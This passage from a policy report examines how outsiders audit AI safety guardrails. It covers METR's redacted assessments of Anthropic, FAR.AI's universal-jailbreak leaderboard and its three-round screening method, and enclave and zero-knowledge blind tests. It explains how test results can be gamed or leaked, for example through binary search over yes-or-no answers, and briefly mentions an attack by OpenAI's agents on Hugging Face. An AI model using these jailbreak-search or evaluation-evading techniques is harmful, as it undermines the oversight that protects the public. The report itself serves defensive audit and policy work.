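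Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them without repairing the underlying flaw. And a tester who finds no jailbreak hasn't shown that none exists. With white-box access, auditors can calculate which small changes to a prompt will push the model towards a harmful answer. They can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether it has hidden dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access too, meaning documents, data and internal test results, so that they can focus on what the developer hasn't tested.

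*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum auditors need, because this access produces concrete evidence about the actual system, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and gives results that match how the system behaves in practice. The paper does not settle when auditors need deeper access.

Black-box testing is useful for a guardrail on a company's own servers because testers attack the product the way most criminals would have to. An attack that requires the weights may never threaten a product that keeps them secret, although jailbreaks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones. A black-box test is enough to prove that a guardrail is weak, but showing that it is strong takes deeper access, and even then the proof is incomplete.

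By late 2026, the argument had shifted towards how much of the evidence auditors should publish. Anthropic says that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes giving evaluators deep access and letting them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that the public would have to rely on opaque judgement. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure, and she doubts that anyone can develop safety standards without seeing the evidence. Her objection is weaker for guardrails, because attack success rates give researchers at least a workable measure that others can check.

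### An audit from vetting to public summary

Suppose a developer wants outsiders to check its biology guardrails before a launch. Published accounts of audits usually cover only some of the stages, so the sequence here combines several accounts.

The developer begins by vetting the testers. Anthropic looks for expertise in how evaluations go wrong and for independence, which rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. For a guardrail audit, the developer should also check how the testers store their findings, since these may include working jailbreaks. Past work for a competitor would generally disqualify someone under the protective order in the authors' case, but it needn't here, because the developer has chosen to give the testers access.

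The contract then fixes the questions, the access and, most importantly, who controls the final text. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, published several evaluations related to Anthropic in autumn 2026 under different terms. For its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. By November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The November terms are the best of the three for readers, who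 would otherwise have no way of knowing that anything was missing from a heavily edited report.

Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors could run almost any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. Auditors could also develop tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Neither method is foolproof, because some results that look harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes about particular requests. The older approach is to have auditors work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Anthropic has taken this approach with METR. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

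Testers can't forget a document once they have read it, so they should first attack the product as ordinary customers and record how far they get. Only then should they receive the scores, the design documents and the unguarded model, before attacking again. Comparing the two rounds would show how much the guardrails depend on secrecy, which is the test Kerckhoffs's principle suggests. Neither company ran this comparison when government testers attacked its systems in 2025.

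The testers should report a serious jailbreak as soon as they can reproduce it, without waiting for the final report. After the developer repairs the flaw, the same testers should try the original attack and several variations on it, since a developer can easily block one wording and leave the weakness open. They should also send harmless biology questions to check that the repair hasn't blocked the whole subject. The 2025 government tests led to security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CAISI (2025). The UK AI Security Institute still tests the most capable models before release, according to a written question and answer in the UK Parliament (Reed and Elmore, 2026).

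The last stage is a public summary. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing the auditors' access and methods. For example, failing to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of security after two days with a public account, but stronger evidence after two months with live scores. A useful summary would give the versions tested, the dates, the hours spent, the access, the number of serious flaws found and repaired, and a general description of anything left out, none of which tells an attacker how to get past the guardrails.

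### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, has shown that a detailed comparison of models can leave out the attacks used to test them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four companies in June and July 2026. They used the companies' programming interfaces, so no developer had to share its files.

The team assembled 1,500 jailbreaks from common, mostly public techniques. A program put together 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500 by hand. They tried these on harmful requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Testing every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so they used three rounds:

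1. Each jailbreak faced eight requests in each field, and went through in a field if it worked on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that field and again had to succeed on half.
3. Those still left faced all 72 requests in the field. A jailbreak that worked on at least 75% of them counted as universal.

The results for the four newest models were very uneven.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by hand | Average cost of finding one at random |
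|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the hand-designed jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one field. The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low, because the automated grader missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures. The dollar figures assume the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices.

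The zeros are weaker evidence than the large numbers. No successes in 1,000 random tries is still consistent with a true success rate of about 0.3%, and FAR.AI counts more than 100 million possible combinations, so some 300,000 could work. That is less likely because all 500 hand-designed attacks also failed. But the team left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which tend to do better against strong defences. The UK AI Security Institute's testers had already made some progress against Fable 5. Timm and colleagues say that passing their test doesn't guarantee security. They also didn't check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate, and an auditor with an unguarded model could have helped to establish this.

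Customers and regulators can still learn from the public version which products fail, in which fields, and whether a new version is an improvement, all without seeing a complete jailbreak. For example, the hand-designed attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than its predecessor in the other four fields.

FAR.AI redacted the operational details of the successful attacks. Before publication, it gave the companies an unredacted version so they could correct errors and improve their defences. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers may also request that version by submitting their name, organisation and intended use. How safe this is depends on how carefully FAR.AI checks the answers, because a form alone would stop few determined attackers.

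Even with redaction, criminals can use a ranking to choose which chatbot to try first. FAR.AI itself warns that terrorists could look for the most vulnerable chatbot. But anyone who can find a jailbreak for tens or hundreds of dollars can find the weakest model without a ranking, while customers and regulators are much less likely to run such tests themselves. The ranking probably does more good than harm, especially if it embarrasses the companies at the bottom into copying defences that their competitors have already described in public.

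### METR's redacted assessment

FAR.AI could publish its numbers because they weren't the part that had to stay secret. METR had a harder problem in November 2026, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That assessment wasn't about guardrails, but it shows what can happen when an auditor sees far more than it can publish.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure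 were 1.3 or three times as fast.

METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

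The access was still worth having, because without an outside reader the public would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring account. Brinsa reports that Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double in its public risk report in August. In the private version that METR read, the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

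Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking to see the evidence, and the company refused on 4 December. In the refusal, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing material, but doesn't prevent a company from showing it privately to a committee.

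Byrne's distinction seems right, and it applies at least as well to guardrails. Anthropic feared that competitors would learn from the evidence. A parliamentary committee isn't a competitor, although its members and staff would add to the number of people who could leak the evidence. A second private reader could also check whether the first had interpreted the evidence reasonably, which matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

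A guardrail audit should usually need fewer redactions than METR's, whose most informative evidence was the company's own research data. The most informative evidence in a guardrail audit is often a success rate, which helps attackers little. Under the same contract terms, however, a developer could still remove an embarrassing success rate by calling it confidential. The contract should therefore list in advance the figures that the auditor may always publish.

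### Who chooses the auditors, and who watches them

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges points out is worth a lot of money. He adds that some of METR's funding is linked to investors in Anthropic.

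METR has nevertheless published criticism of Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report and said it didn't think the report "adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It objected to the reasoning and to a staff survey that it thought provided little evidence about overall risk. METR also gets access and tokens from several competing companies, according to its home page, so it depends less on any one of them. The published criticism is decent evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings, but we can't infer from it what a more distant auditor would have said.

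The stronger remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. Casper and colleagues suggest borrowing from the legal rules on conflicts of interest that govern financial auditors. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund to which all large developers contribute. Under the Illinois law, the developer still picks and pays the auditor.

Small teams also miss things. Gyges gives METR's staff as about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development. Finding jailbreaks takes varied approaches, so a handful of experts who think alike could easily overlook one that an outsider would find quickly. A sensible answer is to combine a small team that has deep access with a large crowd that has only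 the public product. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early discussions with more organisations, including Hugging Face.

Each new auditor is another place secrets can leak from. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, METR saw attackers systematically probing its systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it calls both incidents near-misses and has increased its spending on security. Hugging Face was the target of the July attack by OpenAI's agents.

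Casper and colleagues reply that auditors may be no riskier than a developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. That is fairly convincing for six people who use company hardware at company desks, but much less so for an outside firm that keeps copies of jailbreaks from several developers on its own servers. In that case, the best protection is to keep the copies on each developer's systems and let the auditor take away only the results.

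The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can withdraw voluntary access. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests during the assessment, even though METR says it got more than it had expected. In METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in 2026, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence became public, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. An auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, and a company that expects a bad result can invite no one.

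A contract can discourage a company from withdrawing by letting the auditor announce that the company refused a request or ended the work early, but only a law can make access compulsory. Until more such laws take effect, tests like FAR.AI's are a partial fallback, because a company that sells its chatbot to the public has to let strangers send it prompts.

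## Secure enclaves and proofs that reveal only a result

An auditor who reads a guardrail's design documents can leak them, and a developer that sees an auditor's test prompts can train its model to pass the tests. A secure enclave could prevent both. It is hardware that runs a computation while hiding the data from the machine's operator, and it can attest to which program ran. The developer supplies the guardrail, the auditor supplies the tests, and the enclave releases only the result they agreed on.

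### How a blind test runs

The maker of an enclave chip burns secret numbers into it, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements about itself. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organisations that don't trust each other can build a test on top of this. If an auditor wanted to know how many of 500 disguised weapons questions a classifier blocks, the test would go roughly as follows:

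1. The two sides agree on a program that runs the questions through the classifier, outputs the number blocked and erases everything else. Each side can write its part using a mock version of the other's material.
2. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation. This contains a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, signed with the chip's key. Each side compares the hash with that of the agreed program. It also sends a random number for the enclave to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.
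4. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave has just generated. The developer uses it to encrypt the classifier and the auditor uses it to encrypt the questions, so only that enclave can read them.
5. The enclave runs the program, sends the number to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The first step can be hard because the code that runs a commercial model may be secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the developer hide parts of the code while the enclave checks that those parts use only approved operations, such as adding and multiplying, that can't send data anywhere.

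### What each side still has to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's maker, because anyone with its certification keys could vouch for a fake enclave. They also have to trust all the software inside the enclave, including the operating system. Ideally, outsiders could rebuild every layer from public source code and get the same hash. Otherwise the auditor knows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does.

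A hash reveals changes only to the data it covers. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), which describes a security audit of enclaves that process WhatsApp messages, advises developers to measure all critical data and never trust anything unmeasured. A guardrail's threshold is critical data. If the program reads the threshold from a settings file that the hash doesn't cover, the developer could test the classifier at a stricter threshold than customers get, and the attestation would be the same.

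### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried the idea with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret at stake. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving the computation.

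*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of a larger test, which ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU.

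Most of that penalty arose because Amazon's enclaves ran the model on ordinary processor cores instead of a GPU. The enclave itself made the computation about 2.2 times as expensive as on the same number of cores without one. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full version. A compressed classifier could also judge borderline prompts differently from the real one, so a blind test should use the full version if it fits in the enclave.

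Newer enclaves include a GPU. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (August 2026) announced that outsiders had tested a private Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a single Nvidia H100 in such an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects from chemical weapons to self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers, and neither evaluator could see the weights.

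Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5%, a figure from Nvidia's own published work, not from the pilot. They acknowledge that rewriting Google's code to use only open components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to a test in which nobody could check all the code. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

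Google therefore owned the model, ran the machine and vouched that the machine could be trusted. This arrangement probably protects well against prompts accidentally ending up in training data, which was one of the main worries, but it is much weaker against a developer determined to cheat.

A single H100 is also too small for the largest models. Trask and colleagues plan to use clusters of GPUs next, but the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about a model's design. A separate safety classifier should be easier to fit on one GPU. Anthropic's 2026 system is an exception because its probe reads the main model's activations, so a faithful test would have to load the main model too.

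Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay blind tests more than computing does. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. Such standards might save each pair of organisations from negotiating everything from scratch.

### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which defeats enclaves based on current Intel and AMD chips. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the attacker must have compromised the server's operating system and needs physical access to fit a small device to its memory. The Hacker News (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. Two slightly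 earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek.

The researchers extracted secret keys from fully updated machines. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, which an attacker can use to forge an attestation. They also showed that someone could run AI software without protection while appearing to use Nvidia's protected mode. In a guardrail audit, a cheating host could read the auditor's prompts, copy the developer's classifier or invent the result, and the auditor and developer would still see a valid signature.

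The chipmakers don't regard this as a fault they have to fix. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside what its product is meant to stop. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Nvidia also excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what the H100 protects against, as quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

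That position is defensible for a company renting a server from a cloud provider it mostly trusts, but it poorly suits an audit in which one side physically controls the server. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's maker to break an enclave, but TEE.fail suggests that a provider with physical access could do it alone. The Gemini pilot relied on Intel's TDX, one of the technologies from which the TEE.fail researchers extracted keys. The attestation therefore couldn't have ruled out tampering by Google, though nobody has suggested that any took place.

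The simplest remedy is to put the machine where neither side can reach it alone, such as a neutral data centre or a locked room like those courts already use for source code. Another remedy is to repeat the test on chips from different makers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because a thief needs to break into only one of the machines.

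### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a secret model produced a given result, without revealing the model. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the classifier's weights but hides them. The developer then runs the classifier on each test conversation and returns the verdict with a proof, which anyone can check mathematically without having to trust a chip's maker or a cloud provider.

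A proof hides the guardrail from the auditor, but the developer still sees the test conversations because it runs the classifier itself. An auditor can partly get round this by handing over the tests only after the developer has published its commitment. The developer can't change the committed weights afterwards, though the auditor will need new tests next time.

These proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. The paper proposes a much faster check, but each check reveals some of the model's weights.

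Costs have since fallen sharply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. At that price, 500 test conversations would cost $32 to prove. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, does hide the weights. Solberg reports that it handles a model with about 400 billion parameters at roughly 111 tokens a second on one H100. At that rate, 500 conversations of 1,024 tokens would take about 77 minutes. By default, each proof covers only the next token the model would choose after reading the text. This seriously limits its use for checking a chatbot's whole answer, but matters less for a classifier that could give its verdict in one token.

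FlashProve is fast enough for an audit but still too slow to use on every message. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary eight-GPU server takes to read the same text.

A more awkward problem is that both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas companies normally run models with decimals. Sable's version chose a different next token from the ordinary model at 13.7% of positions in one test, and FlashProve's did so at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions. A guardrail converted this way would probably treat some borderline prompts differently from the one customers use. A developer could avoid the mismatch by serving customers the whole-number version, but that version would be somewhat less accurate.

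Song's alternative checks random samples of the computation that the live system performed. By default it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, a setting chosen to catch companies that swap in a cheaper model. It also leaves out external classifiers unless the developer commits to them separately. So a customer could have a valid proof that the right chatbot wrote an answer without knowing whether a guardrail checked it.

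### What the answers give away

An enclave or a proof can work perfectly and still leak secrets through its answers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. If a secret threshold lies between 0 and 1, an auditor can ask whether it is above 0.5, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. After ten answers, the auditor has narrowed the threshold to a range 1/1,024 wide.

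Attackers gain little from learning a threshold, but the same method can find a jailbreak. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 candidate prompts gets past a classifier. The auditor submits half of them and asks only whether any got through, then repeats this with whichever half contains the jailbreak, identifying it after ten answers. On the live product, an attacker might have to send hundreds of candidates and risk a ban, but an enclave has no account monitoring.

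In general,

most information released = number of runs × log₂(number of possible results)

so an agreement can limit the leak by allowing fewer runs or coarser results. For a test of 500 conversations, the choice of result makes a large difference:

| What the enclave releases | Possible results | Most that one run can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Share blocked, to the nearest 5 percentage points | 21 | 4.4 bits |
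| Exact number blocked | 501 | 9 bits |
| A verdict on each conversation | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 500 bits |

In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff received full written answers so that they could grade them. That is reasonable for judging a chatbot's behaviour, but full answers can carry millions of bits, far more than a score alone would reveal.

Rounding removes little information that an honest auditor could use. If a classifier blocks 73.5% of 500 conversations, the margin of error from chance alone is about four percentage points either way, so the extra digits mean very little. GPT-4o's drop from 100% to 73.5% in longer conversations would still be clear after rounding to the nearest five points.

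But rounding must be combined with a limit on the number of test runs. Otherwise, an auditor could fill most of the test with prompts whose verdicts are obvious, until the total is right at a rounding boundary. One more blocked prompt would then change the published figure, so the score would reveal whether that prompt was blocked. The limit also has to cover all auditors together, because ten auditors with one answer each could pool their answers.

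Developers can exploit repeated runs too. Trask and colleagues cite one leading developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. A developer that can keep resubmitting its classifier to a hidden test could similarly select a version that suits the test, without seeing any of its prompts.

The two sides should also fix the format and timing of the result in advance. A score with twelve decimal places could be used to leak about 40 bits of other information. Song shows that an observer can also eventually learn something from a system's failures to produce a proof, if those failures depend on the model's hidden calculations.

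These limits make repairs harder, because an engineer can't fix a classifier knowing only that it blocks "about 75%" of a secret test. The program could send the developer's security team the prompts that got through and give the auditor only the rounded figure. The auditor would then have to replace those prompts before the next test, but that seems worth doing to get the flaws repaired.

### Which questions a court could settle this way

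A blind test suits a court that wants to know how often a particular version of a guardrail blocks certain prompts. In a case like the Raines', the family's expert could write new test conversations and learn how the classifier handled them without ever getting a copy, and the enclave would keep the classifier confidential permanently. US federal rules generally require expert witnesses to disclose the data behind their opinions, so OpenAI would probably get to read the conversations after the run, but they would have stayed secret long enough to prevent cheating.

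The enclave would have to run the whole system that acted on the conversation, not only the classifier. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, the bug was in the code surrounding the classifier, so a test of the classifier alone would have missed it. Account monitoring is even harder to reproduce, because it depends on what a user did over days or weeks.

Without advance preparation, an enclave can't show that the tested version is the one customers used. At a minimum, the developer could publish a hash of each guardrail version on the day it goes live. A court could then check whether the file in the enclave has the same hash, though a match wouldn't prove that the file had handled any particular conversation.

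Running the live service in an enclave would provide better evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Schnabl and colleagues go further and attach an attestation to every answer, linking the prompt, the answer, the model and its audit score. They suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use this attestation in court to prove that the car's model had passed its audit. For a chatbot conversation from 2025, a court would probably have to rely on the company's ordinary records.

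*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a company could commit to a large model that is really a small one padded with weights that do almost nothing. Its proofs would all be valid, because they show only that the committed weights produced an answer, not that the model is what the company advertised. A developer could likewise prove that its classifier ran on every message even if the classifier blocked almost nothing, so a court would still need test results.

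If a plaintiff blames the training data, a court may also ask what data a classifier was trained on. Zingg and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs of training impractical because they require too much computation. Enclaves can attest to training, but so far only for small models and for fine-tuning. Developers often make safety classifiers by fine-tuning, so attestation may be feasible for future classifiers, but nobody can attest afterwards to training that took place outside an enclave.

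An enclave can't show why people made a decision. It might show that one version of a chatbot never ended a conversation about self-harm, whatever the score, but not whether an engineer had proposed a cut-off, who rejected it, or whether managers had seen the test results by then. In California's suit against OpenAI, a test could confirm that a layer was missing, but evidence of why would have to come from emails, meeting notes and testimony.

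## What software vulnerability disclosure teaches

An enclave or an audit can show that a guardrail lets some prompts through, but someone must then decide who else to tell about those prompts, and when. Software companies have argued over the same decision for decades with the researchers who find flaws in their products, and most companies now follow similar rules. Some governments have also forced companies to report flaws, which is probably the closest precedent for compelled disclosure of guardrails.

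### Secrecy, publication and the 90-day norm

A researcher who finds a flaw can keep quiet about it, but then the maker may never repair it. The opposite is full disclosure, which Hall and colleagues define as telling the public everything about an attack immediately. Many people object that criminals can then use the attack before anyone has a fix.

The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes it after a delay. The delay gives the maker time to fix the flaw, and the planned publication gives it a reason to hurry. Publication also informs everyone else affected by the flaw.

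The best-known timetable comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. With each report, the team used to warn the software's maker that it would publish the details 30 days after a fix if the maker released one within 90 days, and on day 90 if not (Project Zero, 2019). In July 2025 the team kept the 90-day deadline but began a trial of announcing publicly, about a week after each report, that it had reported a flaw (Willis, 2025).

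AI has since made a 90-day disclosure deadline look too long. Anthropic now finds many flaws in other people's software, and in November 2026 it and Project Zero announced shorter disclosure timetables within three days of each other.

| Policy | Publication deadline if there is no fix | If the maker releases a fix before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | Details follow 30 days after the fix |
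| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days | No change to the date |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | No change to the date |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | No change to the date |
| Anthropic, to the end of 2026 | 90 days | Full details follow 45 days after the fix |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | Full details follow 30 days after the fix |

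Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains why Project Zero changed its disclosure policy. Attackers can use language models to find the same flaw sooner. They can also work backwards from a fix to the flaw so quickly that she treats the delay as roughly zero, which makes the old 30 days of silence after a fix pointless. Her team also now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can't keep negotiating over each one. It will no longer let the disclosure date depend on whether a flaw has been fixed.

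Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different people are more often finding the same flaws independently. The old disclosure norms were based on the assumption that this was unlikely.

Anthropic gives makers less time to fix more severe flaws, but Silvanovich refuses to take severity into account because it affects how much harm a flaw does, not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic also negotiates longer periods for flaws that are slow to repair, such as those in critical infrastructure, while Project Zero has abolished most exceptions.

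Software makers told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its disclosure period could expose users to unfixed flaws. They also worried that a company might fix flaws with a public deadline before worse ones without a deadline, or might decide that it could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening the period in stages. Even the old deadline was not always enforced. Anthropic admits that some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished, and is giving the affected projects another 30 days.

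### What publication does to attacks and repairs

The best-known measurement of attacks is *Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, then at the security company Symantec. They had records of which files had appeared, and when, on 11 million computers running the company's software. They matched these records with files later identified as malicious to find attacks that had used a flaw before the public knew about it. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used this way.

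Before a flaw was published, attacks using it lasted 312 days on average and mostly hit few machines. After publication, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, so the study doesn't show what happens when publication reveals a flaw that is new to them. But the results are consistent with the idea that secrecy does little to stop a few skilled attackers and a lot to stop everyone else.

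Publishing a flaw also speeds up its repair. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) studied how long software makers took to release fixes, using records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates disclosure, and the website SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, a maker that hadn't yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, a company with a 1% chance of finishing a fix on any given day has an even chance of finishing within about ten weeks. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, that falls to about four weeks.

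An earlier study by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006) used honeypots, decoy machines that record attacks. Releasing a fix for a flaw that had been secret caused a spike in attacks, presumably because the fix showed attackers where to look. Releasing a fix for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

We can't directly weigh faster repairs against more attacks, because the studies measured different things. But they do suggest that coordinated disclosure became popular because the threat of publication can speed up a repair before anything is published that could help attackers.

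These figures also predate AI that can write attacks, so the delay between publication and widespread attack is probably much shorter now. Nobody seems to have made comparable measurements for guardrails.

### When governments demand the flaws

Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report security flaws in those products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also generally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix exists, or from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

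*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, traced where these vulnerability reports can go. The ministry shares them with the national computer emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rules probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a particular report. But a company can't check what happens to a report once the ministry has it.

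In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program built into much other software, and told the program's volunteer maintainers first. Chinese media reported that the ministry suspended a partnership with the business for six months because it hadn't told the government promptly.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act was more controversial among Western researchers, partly because they had a chance to change it. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to warn a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in a product. They must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

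In October 2023, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the draft. They warned that dozens of government bodies would gain access to a running list of unfixed flaws, which would tempt spies and attract hackers. They wanted the law to bar governments from using the reports for surveillance or attacks, and to require reports only after a fix was available.

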